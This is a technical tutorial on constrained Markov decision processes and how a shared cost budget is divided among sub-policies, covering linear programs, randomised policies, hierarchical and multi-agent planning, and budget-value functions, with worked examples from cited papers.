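# Constrained Markov decision processes with a shared cost budget: how the budget is divided among sub-policies

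## Planning under a bound on a second cost

A constrained Markov decision process is a mathematical model of step-by-step choice under uncertainty. A planner looks for the plan with the lowest expected cost of one kind among those that keep a second kind of cost under a fixed limit. The first cost might be time, and the second fuel, money, damage or the chance of an accident. *Heuristic Search in Dual Space for Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (Trevizan, Thiébaux and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a drone on a search and rescue mission. The drone should miss as few targets as possible while keeping its mission time, battery use and probability of entering dangerous areas within acceptable limits. These quantities could be combined into a single score, but someone would then have to decide how much battery use is worth one missed target, and a limit is usually easier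 to state and defend.

Planning under a cost limit is harder when the plan has parts, such as the legs of a delivery route or the vehicles in a fleet. Each part involves its own decisions, but the limit on fuel or damage applies to the whole plan. A person or algorithm must therefore decide how much of the limit each part may use.

### Markov decision processes and stochastic shortest paths

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions available in each state, a cost C(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a probability P(s′ | s, a) of then moving to state s′. "Markov" means these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy specifies how to choose an action in each state. A deterministic policy always chooses the same action in a given state, while a randomised policy (also called "stochastic") may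 draw the action at random with fixed probabilities.

The definition does not specify when costs stop accumulating. In a stochastic shortest path problem (SSP), they stop when the agent reaches a goal state, and the aim is to get there at the least expected total cost. In an ordinary shortest path problem, the agent chooses the next node at each step, whereas in an SSP it chooses among probability distributions over next nodes, so both the path and its length are random. Eaton and Zadeh first formulated the problem as one of pursuit, in which a pursuer tries to catch a randomly moving target in the least expected time. The current name comes from Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis's *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (1991), by which time the problem already had three other names.

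A policy that reaches the goal with probability one is called proper. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis assume that at least one proper policy exists and that every improper one runs up an infinite cost from some starting state. Under these assumptions, plus a technical one that holds whenever the actions are finite in number, the best expected cost from each state, V(s), is the only solution of Bellman's equation:

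V(s) = min over a of [ C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ], where the sum is over next states s′ and V = 0 at the goal.

The cost of a state is the cost of the best action there plus the average cost of the next state. Picking a minimising action in each state gives an optimal deterministic policy.

The SSP is more general than it looks. A problem with a fixed number of steps is an SSP whose state includes the current time step. A problem that discounts future costs is also an SSP, because the discount can be treated as a fixed chance that the run ends at each step, as Piunovskiy and Zhang (2024) recount in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with an absorbing state*.

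### Adding the second cost

A constrained SSP has two cost functions where the SSP had one. The primary cost C₀ is the quantity to minimise, and the secondary cost C₁ is the quantity to keep under a bound Δ. Writing E for the average over all the ways a run can turn out under policy π, the problem is:

minimise E[ Σ C₀(s, a) ] over policies π, subject to E[ Σ C₁(s, a) ] ≤ Δ,

where both sums run over the steps from the start to the goal. A constrained MDP is the same thing for MDPs in general. There can be several secondary costs, each with its own bound, but one is enough to produce nearly all the difficulties.

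Work on such models goes back at least to the 1970s. The standard source is Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). It covers discounted, average and total costs and explains the two main ways to solve the problem, linear programming and Lagrangian methods.

Without constraints, Bellman's equation lets a planner choose the best action in a state by looking only at that state and its successors. This no longer works when the total second cost is bounded, because whether a damaging shortcut is acceptable in one state depends on how much damage the policy does everywhere else, including on branches that a given run never visits. *Resource-Driven Mission-Phasing Techniques for Constrained Agents in Stochastic Environments* (2014) calls it "surprisingly hard" to extend the classical algorithms to additional constraints.

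One can write a separate value function for each cost and require a single policy to produce all of them. Trevizan and colleagues show that the unknown action probabilities then multiply the unknown values. This makes the problem non-convex, so a search can settle on a solution that is best only among nearby solutions. They call the problem intractable for all but the smallest cases.

### The linear program over occupation measures

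To get round this, one solves for the occupation measure x(s, a) instead of values and action probabilities. It is the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s during a run. Suppose a robot pushes a stuck door until it opens, and each push opens it with probability 1/2. The robot needs two pushes on average, so x(door, push) = 2. If each push does 3 units of damage, the expected damage is 2 × 3 = 6. Any expected cost is a sum of such products over states and actions, so it is linear in x.

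Not every table of numbers x belongs to a real policy, because an agent can leave a state only as often as it enters. Let out(s) be the sum of x(s, a) over the actions available in s, and let in(s) be the expected number of arrivals in s, which is the sum of x(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′) over all states s′ and actions a′. The constrained SSP is then this linear program:

minimise Σ x(s, a) C₀(s, a), subject to

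- **conservation of flow:** out(s) − in(s) = 1 if s is the starting state, and 0 for every other state that is not a goal;
- **reaching the goal:** the sum of in(g) over the goal states g is 1;
- **the cost constraint:** Σ x(s, a) C₁(s, a) ≤ Δ;
- **no negative counts:** x(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state and action.

Trevizan and colleagues interpret it as a flow problem. One unit of flow enters at the starting state, actions split it and move it through the network, and all of it must leave at the goals. At the stuck door, the flow out is x and the flow returning is x/2, since half the pushes leave the robot where it was. The first line gives x − x/2 = 1, so x = 2, as before.

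To recover a policy from the solution, divide each count by the total for its state:

π(a | s) = x(s, a) / out(s).

If the agent visits s four times on average and takes action a on three of those visits, the policy takes a in s with probability 3/4. The policy doesn't need to specify an action for states with out(s) = 0, because the agent never reaches them.

Each additional secondary cost adds only one line of the third kind, regardless of the problem's size. Some runs may end in a state from which the goal cannot be reached. Trevizan and colleagues handle these dead ends by adding outlets for the flow, with a fixed penalty for using them. The amount of flow through the outlets equals the probability of getting stuck. The probability of failure can therefore be treated like any other secondary cost, since it is the expected value of a cost that is 1 when failure happens and 0 otherwise.

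Linear programs take only polynomial time to solve, so in theory the constrained problem is no harder than the unconstrained one. In practice the program has to list every state reachable from the start, even if a good policy visits a tiny fraction of them. Trevizan and colleagues' algorithm, i-dual, builds the program gradually. It begins with only the starting state and treats the states at the edge of the explored region as temporary goals, each with an optimistic estimate of the remaining costs. It then solves this small program and expands only the edge states that receive flow in the solution. On their benchmarks this cut running time and memory by up to two orders of magnitude compared with the full program.

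### Why the best policy may have to be randomised

Suppose a vehicle can take either of two roads. The short road takes 10 minutes and does 4 units of damage. The long road takes 20 minutes and does none. The bound Δ is 1.

A deterministic policy must take the long road, which needs 20 minutes, because the short road breaks the bound. If the policy can randomise, the linear program is to minimise 10x₁ + 20x₂ subject to x₁ + x₂ = 1 and 4x₁ ≤ 1, where x₁ and x₂ are the probabilities of taking the short and long roads. Its solution is x₁ = 1/4 and x₂ = 3/4, which gives an expected damage of exactly 1 and reduces the expected time to 17.5 minutes.

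On a chart with damage along one axis and time along the other, the two deterministic policies are two points. Drawing lots between them reaches every point on the straight line that joins them, and the bound cuts the line partway along. Without a bound there is never a reason to stop partway, because the cheapest point of a line segment is always one of its ends. (If the whole segment is equally cheap, an end is still as good as anything else.)

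*Solving Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Scalarisation* (Schmalz and Trevizan, 2025) gives an example with two secondary costs. A commuter wants to get to work as fast as possible, using on average at most 15 in money and 10 in effort. Running and taking a taxi are equally fast, but neither stays within both limits. The only optimal policy is to choose between them with a fair coin, which meets both limits exactly on average. The commuter could also try to catch a train, but the optimal policy doesn't use this option.

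Constrained problems require little randomness. Piunovskiy and Zhang prove, under mild conditions, that with J bounds on total cost an optimal solution mixes at most J + 1 deterministic policies, so a problem with a single budget needs at most two. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* gives a matching result for discounted problems: with M constraints, some optimal policy uses at most M more actions than a deterministic one would. This limit follows from the linear program. If the program has a solution, it has one at a corner of the feasible region, where there are no more non-zero counts than binding equations. Each visited state contributes one equation and needs at least one action. The budget adds one equation, which leaves room for one extra action in one state.

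The agent can choose an action at random each time it reaches that state, or it can choose a deterministic policy at random at the start and follow it for the whole run. With suitable probabilities, both methods have the same expected costs.

Still, many users do not want a randomised plan. Schmalz and Trevizan, in a 2024 paper on deterministic policies for the same problem, mention aviation and multi-agent systems as fields where practical considerations often rule out randomised policies. Requiring a deterministic policy makes the problem much harder to solve, because the solver can no longer use the straight line between the two points.

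### On average or on every run, in total or at each instant

In the two-road example, the vehicle suffers 4 units of damage on a quarter of its trips. This is four times the bound, but the policy satisfies the constraint because the bound applies only to average damage. For a nonnegative cost, an average of Δ guarantees only that the probability of the cost reaching kΔ is at most 1/k. Under the two-road policy, the probability equals this limit for k = 4.

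*Constrained Multiagent Markov Decision Processes* (De Nijs, Walraven and colleagues, 2021) calls a bound soft if it must hold on average and hard if it must hold however the random events turn out. The survey covers planning for several agents that share resources, but the distinction also applies to one agent.

A hard bound is often impossible to meet. In the stuck-door example, each push does one unit of damage. The average damage is 2, but the robot needs more than ten pushes about once in a thousand runs, and enough failed pushes in a row would exceed any finite limit. Trevizan and colleagues point out that a bound on every run makes most SSPs infeasible, because a run can last longer than any given number of steps if the policy can return to a state it has already visited.

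De Nijs and colleagues give several reasons why a soft bound may be good enough. An advertiser runs many campaigns, so overspending on one and underspending on another even out. A power cable that briefly carries too much current heats up and then cools down without harm. In maintenance planning, many serious defects at once may be so unlikely that preparing for them would make the whole plan far too cautious. They recommend a hard bound where exceeding the limit causes serious harm, such as a blackout. The argument from repetition is weakest for a task that happens only once, such as a robot leaving a burning building, because there are no other runs over which to average the damage.

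The survey also separates constraints by the time they cover. A budget constraint limits total use over the whole run, because the resource is used up, as money and battery energy are. An instantaneous constraint limits use at each moment, because the resource becomes available again, as bandwidth and road lanes do. Combining the two distinctions gives four kinds of bound. In the table, c(t) is the total amount in use or spent at step t.

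| | Soft (on average) | Hard (on every run) |
|---|---|---|
| **Budget over the whole run** | E[ Σ c(t) ] ≤ Δ; advertising money over many campaigns | Σ c(t) ≤ Δ in every case; the charge in a battery |
| **Limit at each instant** | E[ c(t) ] ≤ Δ for each t; a cable that may run hot for a while | c(t) ≤ Δ for each t, in every case; a grid where overload means a blackout |

Budgets are more general than instantaneous limits, since a limit at one instant is a budget that only the actions of that instant can draw on. Budgets also require more bookkeeping, because what an agent may do now depends on how much of the budget is left. Instantaneous limits are complicated in a different way, because there tends to be one for every time step and an agent may value capacity far more at one hour than at another.

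Whether a bound is soft or hard matters more for computation than its timespan. The linear program above handles soft bounds of either timespan and can be solved in polynomial time. For limits at each instant, one adds the time step to the state and writes one constraint per step. The program cannot represent hard bounds. De Nijs and colleagues note that if planners divide a hard budget in advance, each agent's share has to cover the most that agent could ever use, and part of it will go unused in most runs.

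### Plans made of parts

A sub-policy is the policy for one part of a larger plan. These parts arise in three main ways, and the shared bound takes a slightly different form in each.

The most concrete case is a plan made of activities, some in sequence and some on branches. Hong and Williams (2022), in *Hierarchical Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Planning via Cost Budget Allocation*, describe a robot that must get out of a six-room building during a fire. At the upper level it chooses which doors and hallways to head for. The hallways are always clear, but each door is locked with probability 0.1, and a locked door means a detour. At the lower level, "go to door 1" is a planning problem in its own right, an SSP on a grid in which some squares are hazardous. The bound applies to the whole escape: the damage from the fire must not exceed Δ. (Their name for the two-level model is the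 hierarchical constrained SSP.)

The robot will not carry out every activity in its plan, so the damage from each one counts in proportion to how likely it is. If L(E) is the probability that the robot executes activity E, and g(E) is the expected damage once it does, the bound is

Σ L(E) g(E) ≤ Δ, summed over the activities in the plan.

Here L(E) is the execution likelihood. If the robot takes a detour only when one particular door is locked, which has likelihood 0.1, and the detour does 10 units of damage, it uses 0.1 × 10 = 1 unit of Δ. The same risk therefore uses less of Δ on a rare branch than on a common one, at least while the bound is soft.

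Options are a more general version of the same idea. An option, also called a macro action or a skill, is a ready-made policy for a subtask, such as crossing a room or flying one segment of an air route, together with a condition for when it ends. The upper-level planner treats the whole option as a single action with a known expected cost and a known distribution over outcomes, so it makes far fewer decisions. One can also plan or learn each option separately and then reuse it. According to Hong and Williams, most research on options minimises one expected cost and sets no bound on a second. They illustrate this limitation with an aircraft that routinely flies a published route segment until a storm lies over it. Flying the segment then becomes a planning problem too, and it matters whether the fuel on board will last the whole journey.

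In the third setting the parts are separate agents acting side by side: electric cars that charge from the same local network, bridges that a city maintains out of one fund, or internet users whom an advertiser wants to reach with one budget. De Nijs and colleagues assume that each agent i has its own MDP, and that nothing one agent does changes the states or rewards of another. All that the agents have in common is the resource. Every agent acts, so there are no execution likelihoods to weigh by, and a soft shared budget is simply

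Σ xᵢ(s, a) cᵢ(s, a) ≤ Δ, summed over all agents i, states s and actions a,

where xᵢ is the occupation measure of agent i and cᵢ is its consumption.

Treating such a group as one big MDP is intractable because twenty agents with ten states each have 10²⁰ joint states. The linear program avoids this by using separate flow equations for each agent. With four actions per state, the twenty agents need 20 × 10 × 4 = 800 unknowns (for each time step, if the plan has a fixed length). Each agent's policy then depends only on its own state. The resulting joint policy is still optimal under a soft bound, but under a hard bound an agent could do better by tracking how much the others have already used.

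In this stacked program, each flow equation involves a single agent, and only the budget constraint involves more than one. Without that constraint, the program would split into twenty small, independent problems.

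## Why a shared bound ties the parts together

If the agents shared no bound, a planner could solve each agent's problem separately and combine the policies. Together they would form the best joint policy, because the total cost is a sum and no agent's choices affect another agent's term.

Researchers call a model weakly coupled when a shared limit is the only link between its parts, but they use the term for two kinds of limit. In *Budget Allocation using Weakly Coupled, Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Boutilier and Lu (2016) use a single budget for a whole advertising campaign, shared by the plans for all the targeted users. *Achieving an O(1/N) Optimality Gap in Average-Reward Weakly-Coupled MDPs* (2026) defines the model with budgets that apply at every time step.

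Weakly coupled sub-problems have few links between them, but a single link can matter a great deal. In *Optimal Resource Allocation and Policy Formulation in Loosely-Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, Dolgov and Durfee (2004) imagine a group of rovers on a remote planet that share a base station's limited stock of fuel, batteries and cameras. The allocation of this equipment and the rovers' policies depend on each other. To find out what a camera is worth to one rover, a planner has to work out what the rover would do with it, which is itself a planning problem because the rover's actions can fail. But the planner can't settle the rover's policy before knowing what equipment it will carry.

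Hong and Williams's robot, which has to escape a burning building, faces the same problem. For the activity "go to door 1", the robot should take the quickest path across the room, whatever lies behind the door, unless there is a limit on damage, in which case the best path also depends on how close to the fire it may go. In their simulated building, each move slips to the left with probability 0.075 and to the right with probability 0.075, and a hazardous square does 50 units of damage. One step alongside such a square therefore does 0.075 × 50 = 3.75 units of damage on average. The step may save time, but planning within the first room can't determine whether it is worth the damage, because that depends on whether the robot could save more time by accepting those 3.75 units in another room.

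### A plan with two parts

A small example makes the coupling exact. A plan consists of part A followed by part B, and each part has three possible sub-policies, all deterministic. A faster sub-policy does more damage:

| Damage | Minutes for A | Minutes for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 30 |
| 2 | 16 | 27 |
| 4 | 14 | 15 |

Without a bound, each part takes its fastest sub-policy, and the plan needs 14 + 15 = 29 minutes and does 8 units of damage. Now let the global bound Δ be 4. Of the nine combinations, six stay within it, with these total times:

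| | B does 0 damage | B does 2 | B does 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A does 0 damage** | 50 | 47 | 35 |
| **A does 2** | 46 | 43 | over the bound |
| **A does 4** | 44 | over the bound | over the bound |

The best sub-policy for A is the 14-minute one if B does no damage, the 16-minute one if B does 2 units, and the 20-minute one if B does 4. Each of A's three sub-policies is best for some choice of B, so nobody can rank them by looking at A alone.

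An equal split gives each part a budget share of 2, and the plan takes 16 + 27 = 43 minutes. The optimal plan gives the whole budget to B and takes 20 + 15 = 35 minutes. If A gets it all, the plan takes 44 minutes. Choosing between sub-policies at random wouldn't improve on 35 minutes. It would help under the equal split, where using B's 30-minute and 15-minute sub-policies with equal probability would average 22.5 minutes and 2 units of damage, but the total would still be 38.5 minutes.

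One might hope to start from the equal split and improve one part at a time. This gets nowhere. While B does 2 units of damage, A can't do more than 2, and it already has its fastest sub-policy at that level. The same goes for B while A stays put. The 44-minute plan is stuck in the same way. The only way out is to change both parts at once: take 2 units from A, which costs 4 minutes, and give them to B, which saves 12. (Methods that split the budget by marginal value rest on this comparison.)

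### Too small a share, too large a share

Hong and Williams note that if an activity's share of the budget is too small, the robot moves more cautiously than it has to, perhaps while the other activities cause hardly any damage. They add that too large a share leaves less for the other activities, even where they could have used the budget better.

Both errors occur in the equal split. B takes 27 minutes, compared with 15 in the best plan. The extra 12 minutes are B's local conservatism, the time it loses because its share of the budget is smaller than in the best plan. A takes 16 minutes, compared with 20 in the best plan. Someone who inspected A alone would find nothing wrong with it, since its sub-policy is the best available for its share and is 4 minutes faster than in the best plan. The whole plan is still 8 minutes slower than the best one, even though every sub-policy is optimal for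 its share.

Moving a split towards the best one doesn't always help either. Suppose A gets a share of 1 and B a share of 3, halfway between the equal split and the optimum. A has no sub-policy that does 1 unit of damage, so it uses the one that does none, and B uses the one that does 2. The plan leaves half the budget unspent and takes 20 + 27 = 47 minutes, which is worse than the equal split.

Needless caution can do much more harm than in this example. In *SafeDiSTL*, Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026) trained three simulated robots to push a package past an obstacle to a goal. The robots shared a reward for progress and were penalized whenever the package came too close to the obstacle. When all three received the same penalty, they kept the package clear in 74% of test runs but reached the goal in only 0.5%. Zheng and colleagues attribute such failures to conflicting corrections, in which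 every robot changes course when only one needs to, and the team gets stuck. When each robot was penalized according to how strongly its actions affected the clearance, the team kept the package clear in 82% of runs and reached the goal in 42%.

These robots divided a charge during training, which is not quite the same as a planner dividing a budget in advance. Equal division also didn't always do badly. In a traffic task from the same work, six districts controlled how many cars they sent into a shared centre. Equal charges preserved 79% of the trips that unconstrained training achieved, compared with 71% for tailored charges, and both kept the centre almost free of overload. Perhaps the districts were similar enough for an equal charge to be about right, whereas in the package task the robot best placed to steer round the obstacle had a different job from the other two.

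### Parts that may never be carried out

Part B has so far always followed part A. Suppose the robot needs B only if it finds a certain door locked, and that this happens half the time. B's execution likelihood is then 1/2, and both its time and its damage count half in the expected totals:

expected time = (time of A) + ½ (time of B),

expected damage = (damage of A) + ½ (damage of B) ≤ 4.

B's 15-minute sub-policy now uses only 2 units of the budget, which leaves 2 for A. The best plan combines it with A's 16-minute sub-policy and takes 16 + 7.5 = 23.5 minutes on average. A planner who forgets the weight and counts B's damage in full will think that the same sub-policy uses all 4 units, so A must do no damage. That plan takes 20 + 7.5 = 27.5 minutes on average, and its true expected damage is only 2, which leaves half the budget unused.

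The weight also changes the bound that B's planner should use. If B gets the whole budget, it may do up to 4 ÷ ½ = 8 units of damage whenever the robot carries it out, twice the global bound. For a detour with a likelihood of 0.1, the limit is 40. Hong and Williams use this quotient, Δ divided by the smallest likelihood an activity can have, as a simple upper limit on the shares worth considering. The 23.5-minute plan does 6 units of damage on runs that include B and 2 on runs that don't, so a run that has reached B may look like a breach if judged alone.

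All this holds for a soft bound. If the bound is hard and the table gives the worst damage each sub-policy can do, the runs that include B must also stay within 4. Then counting B's damage in full is correct, and the 27.5-minute plan is the best.

The likelihoods depend on the upper-level plan. If the robot heads for another door, the activities behind door 1 drop to a likelihood of zero and use none of the budget, however dangerous they are. If a change of route instead raises the likelihood of B from one half to one, the expected damage of the 23.5-minute plan rises from 4 to 6, although neither sub-policy has changed. So a planner who changes the route has to check the budget split again.

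Boutilier and Lu apply the same weighting inside a single process, at every step. Say an action costs c and leads to state j with probability pⱼ. If the planner has a budget b before the action and lets the process spend bⱼ from state j onwards, then, leaving aside discounting, the requirement is

c + Σ pⱼ bⱼ ≤ b, summed over the possible next states j.

If 3 units remain after subtracting the action's cost, a next state with probability 1/4 could receive up to 12 units, provided the other next states get none.

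### Where one part ends, the next begins

Consecutive parts are also linked in a way that doesn't depend on the budget, because each part starts in the state where the previous one ended. Hong and Williams include this in their model as a separate condition, which requires the probability distribution over an activity's end states to equal the distribution over its successor's start states.

In the two-part plan, A ends in the same place under all three sub-policies, so the figures for B don't depend on which one A uses. That changes if A's harmless 20-minute sub-policy instead ends at a side door, from which everything in B takes 10 minutes longer. In the earlier case where B always follows A, giving the whole budget to B then takes 20 + 25 = 45 minutes. The equal split still takes 43 minutes and is now the best split.

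The classic illustration, which involves no budget, is a two-room maze in Dietterich's (1999) *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*. A robot is in the left room, and its goal is in the right room. Two doors connect the rooms, and each move costs 1. The goal is 2 moves from the upper door and 6 from the lower one. If the task for the left room is only to get out, the best local policy is to take the nearer door. A robot 2 moves from the lower door and 4 from the upper one would then need 2 + 6 = 8 moves to reach the goal, although the route through the upper door takes only 4 + 2 = 6.

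Dietterich calls a policy recursively optimal if each part is the best possible given the parts below it, and hierarchically optimal if no policy that fits the hierarchy does better overall. Taking the nearer door is recursively optimal but not hierarchically optimal. Recursive optimality is the weaker standard, but it lets one solve a subtask without knowing where it will be used, and then reuse the solution elsewhere. In the maze, attaching a value of −2 to the upper door and −6 to the lower one fixes the problem by making the local task reflect what comes next. A programmer who could guess such values for every subtask could solve the subtasks separately and still get a hierarchically optimal policy, but the right values depend on the rest of the plan.

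Poorly chosen end conditions can waste a few moves or, worse, keep the robot from ever reaching the goal. In a variant of the maze, the robot can also move west, and the task for the right room ends when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room. From most squares a door is closer than the goal, so the robot walks back into the left room. The task there is to leave, so the robot returns to the right room and repeats the cycle forever.

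Watanabe, van der Vegt and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Curves for Compositionally Model Checking String Diagrams of MDPs*, illustrate the difficulty with a component that has two exits. One policy reaches the first exit with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.4, while another policy reaches them with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1. If both exits lead to the goal, the first policy is better, with a success rate of 0.6 against 0.4. If only the first exit does, the second policy is better, with 0.3 against 0.2. Watanabe and colleagues therefore compute the whole curve of best trade-offs for each component and choose a point on it only when they put the components together. Marthi, Russell and Andre (2012), in *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition*, write that a designer can either ignore the value of the exits and risk a poor plan, or represent those values,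 which is difficult because they summarise everything that happens afterwards. In their solution, the higher-level routine passes the exit values down, restricted to the variables that matter to that routine and that the subtask can affect.

Without a budget, this link runs mostly one way. Planning for A requires the value of each exit, but planning for B doesn't require knowing where A will end, because an ordinary MDP has a policy that is best from every starting state. With a budget, there may be no such policy. Dolgov and Durfee prove this with two identical agents that share two different tools. An agent needs the first tool to do well in state 1 and the second tool to do well in state 2. If the first agent starts in state 1 and the second in state 2, giving each agent the tool for its starting state yields an expected total reward of 0. If they start the other way round, the same allocation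 yields −10, while swapping the tools would restore the 0. The agents in this example don't use up their tools, but Dolgov and Durfee note that the same result was already well known for bounds on total expected cost. With a shared budget, then, B's best sub-policy can depend on where A ends as well as on how much A spends.

Sometimes a designer can remove this second link. *Abstraction-Refinement for Hierarchical Probabilistic Models* (2022) assumes that locally best sub-policies are good enough, and gives cases where this holds, such as when a subroutine leaves nothing to choose or a finished task has no influence on later ones. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (2023) gives each subtask a set of permitted entry states and a minimum probability of success. One subtask can follow another only if every exit state of the earlier one is a permitted entry state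 of the later one, so the later subtask can start wherever the earlier one exits. This makes the method somewhat conservative, since each subtask has to handle entry states that may hardly ever occur.

### When a split leaves a part with no solution

So far, a bad split has only made the plan slower, because both A and B can avoid damage. Suppose B has only its 15-minute sub-policy, which does 4 units of damage. The equal split gives B a budget of 2, so B can't use that sub-policy, even though the 35-minute plan is still feasible. Boutilier and Lu rule this out by assuming that every state has an action with zero cost. That assumption holds for an advertiser, who can always choose not to advertise, but it may not hold for a robot in a burning room, where every way out may do some damage.

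Sah and Keshavan (2026), in *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters*, measured how often this kind of failure happens among simulated robots that must not collide. Each robot has a safety filter, a small optimisation problem it solves at every control step, 50 times a second, to stay safe while changing its intended acceleration as little as possible. Each pair of robots less than 2.4 metres apart shares one requirement on their combined motion, and an allocation fixes the fraction each robot must meet. A robot with several neighbours has to meet several fractions at once with a single acceleration along its heading. In a crowd, there may be no acceleration that meets them all, even though a neighbour could meet more than its own fraction.

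They compared three allocations: equal fractions, fractions weighted by each robot's capability, and fractions that a linear program recomputes at each step to make the worst-off robot's safety margin as large as possible. In one illustrative run with five robots, a robot's local problem had no solution at 45%, 32% and 0.3% of the steps respectively. The larger experiment used fleets of 6 to 12 robots, with 160 random tasks for identical fleets and 160 for mixed ones:

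| Allocation | Steps with no local solution, identical robots | The same, mixed robots | Mixed-fleet runs that violated the safety distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50.4% | 51.0% | 118 of 160 |
| By capability | 48.2% | 49.2% | 121 of 160 |
| Optimised | 6.0% | 6.2% | 24 of 160 |

Weighting by capability, which helped in the five-robot run, has almost no advantage here. The rule ignores how many neighbours a robot has and where they are. Crowding raised the failure rate of the equal allocation from 27% of steps with 6 identical robots to 69% with 12, but raised that of the optimised allocation only from 5% to 7%. Sah and Keshavan also ran a central filter that controls all the robots together and requires no split. It failed at 6.8% of steps for identical robots and 5.6% for mixed ones, so the division caused most of the failures under the two simple rules. With the optimised division,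 each robot solves its own small problem, but the linear program that sets the fractions requires the state of the whole fleet.

In this setting, some joint solutions may also be impossible to reproduce with any split. A robot hemmed in by two others may have to move towards one of them while that neighbour backs away by more than the pair's whole requirement. The first robot's fraction would then have to be negative, which the method doesn't allow. A budget for damage or fuel doesn't have this problem. Any joint plan that stays within Δ has at least one workable split, which gives each part exactly what the plan spends there.

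The robots' requirements are limits at each instant, not a cumulative budget. Nothing gets used up, and a robot that does more than its fraction now gets no credit for it later. Sah and Keshavan also warn that their test of whether a solution exists applies only to the present moment and doesn't guarantee one for the rest of the path. Their percentages therefore can't be used to predict how often an equal split of a fuel budget would fail.

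## Value as a function of the budget, and splitting by marginal gain

Dividing a budget well requires knowing how much each part's expected value would change if its share were slightly larger or smaller. Solving a constrained MDP doesn't provide this, because it gives the best policy for only one bound, chosen in advance. Boutilier and Lu instead solve each part for all budgets at once and divide the budget afterwards. Their model, the budgeted MDP, has the states, actions and costs of a constrained MDP but no fixed bound. Its solution is a budget-value function V(s, b), the best expected value the part can achieve from state s if it may spend at most b on average from then on.

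In the two-part plan, A takes 20, 16 or 14 minutes for 0, 2 or 4 units of damage, and B takes 30, 27 or 15. These figures are two budget-value functions, with minutes to minimise instead of a reward to maximise. When a part is itself an MDP, we first have to compute its function, which requires dividing a budget inside the part.

### Paying for an action and dividing the rest

Boutilier and Lu use dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of the plan. Let Vₜ(i, b) be the value of state i with t steps to go and a budget of b. Taking action a there brings a reward r(i, a), costs c(i, a) and leads to state j with probability pⱼ. As described earlier, the planner pays for the action and gives each possible next state j a budget bⱼ, which counts in proportion to its probability. Leaving out discounting, the value is:

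Vₜ(i, b) = max over a and all bⱼ of [ r(i, a) + Σ pⱼ Vₜ₋₁(j, bⱼ) ],

subject to c(i, a) + Σ pⱼ bⱼ ≤ b.

Suppose the robot is about to take an action that lasts 5 minutes and does 1 unit of damage. Afterwards it faces either part A or part B, each with probability 1/2. Each part has three levels of damage, so there are nine ways to set the two budgets. The combination of 0 for A and 4 for B needs a budget of 1 + ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 3 and takes 5 + ½ × 20 + ½ × 15 = 22.5 minutes on average. Giving 2 to each also needs a budget of 3 but takes 26.5 minutes, so the planner can discard it. Five combinations survive:

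| Budget before the action | Budget if A follows | Budget if B follows | Expected minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 28 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 22.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 20.5 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 19.5 |

When the budget rises from 2 to 3, A's allowance falls from 2 to 0 because the budget now covers B's 15-minute sub-policy. With deterministic policies, a larger budget can therefore reduce one outcome's allowance, so the planner can't find the best division of 3 by adding to the best division of 2.

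### Useful levels, steps and straight lines

Boutilier and Lu call a budget level useful if every smaller budget gives a worse result. The integer levels 1 to 5 in the table are useful, but 2.5 is not, because a deterministic policy can do no more with 2.5 than with 2. The budget-value function for deterministic policies is therefore a step function that changes only at useful levels. A plan with a fixed number of steps has finitely many useful levels.

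Randomised policies fill in the gaps between levels with straight lines, as they did between the two roads. This makes some levels useless. B's 27-minute sub-policy is useless because tossing a coin between the other two causes the same average damage and takes 22.5 minutes on average. Level 2 in the table above is useless for the same reason, since a coin toss between levels 1 and 3 averages 26.25 minutes, while level 2 takes 28.

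Removing all such points leaves a chain of straight segments whose gain per unit of budget falls from one to the next, so the function is concave (for minutes, the time saved is concave). Concavity holds in general because policies can be mixed. Suppose a fair coin toss at the start chooses between the best policy for a budget of 2 and the best policy for a budget of 6. This spends 4 on average and achieves the average of their two values, so the best policy for 4 must do at least as well. Boutilier and Lu prove that the function is concave for any horizon and consists of finitely many segments if the horizon is finite.

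Concavity also simplifies the dynamic program, because the planner can merge the next states' segments in decreasing order of gain per unit instead of trying every combination of budgets. B has one segment, which saves 15 minutes for 4 units, or 3.75 minutes per unit. A has two, which save 2 minutes per unit and then 1. If each part follows with probability 1/2, every segment's length and gain are halved, so its gain per unit stays the same. Starting from 30 minutes at a budget of 1, B's segment reduces the time to 22.5 minutes at a budget of 3, and A's two segments reduce it to 20.5 at 4 and 19.5 at 5. The planner does this for each available action, plots all the resulting points together and keeps the outer boundary.

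### The number of segments

The drawback is that the number of segments in the curves can grow exponentially with the number of steps. If an action can lead to at most d next states, its curve merges up to d earlier curves, and the planner then combines the curves of all |A| actions. Each step backwards can therefore multiply the number of segments by |A| × d, so the upper limit after t steps is on the order of (|A| d)ᵗ. With 4 actions and 3 next states, that is nearly 62 billion segments after ten steps.

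Real curves are much simpler than this limit allows, though still unwieldy. Boutilier and Lu tested a made-up advertising problem with 15 states of customer interest, five levels of advertising and 50 steps. The exact curves had 3,066 segments per state on average. Many of these segments had almost the same slope as their neighbours, so the researchers tried deleting points where the curve hardly bends:

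| Method | Segments per state | Seconds | Largest error in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 3,066 | 1,055 | none |
| Mild pruning | 18 | 17.5 | 4.84 |
| Aggressive pruning | 10 | 10.4 | 4.84 |
| Mild pruning for 45 steps, then 5 exact steps | 481 | 28.7 | 0.21 |

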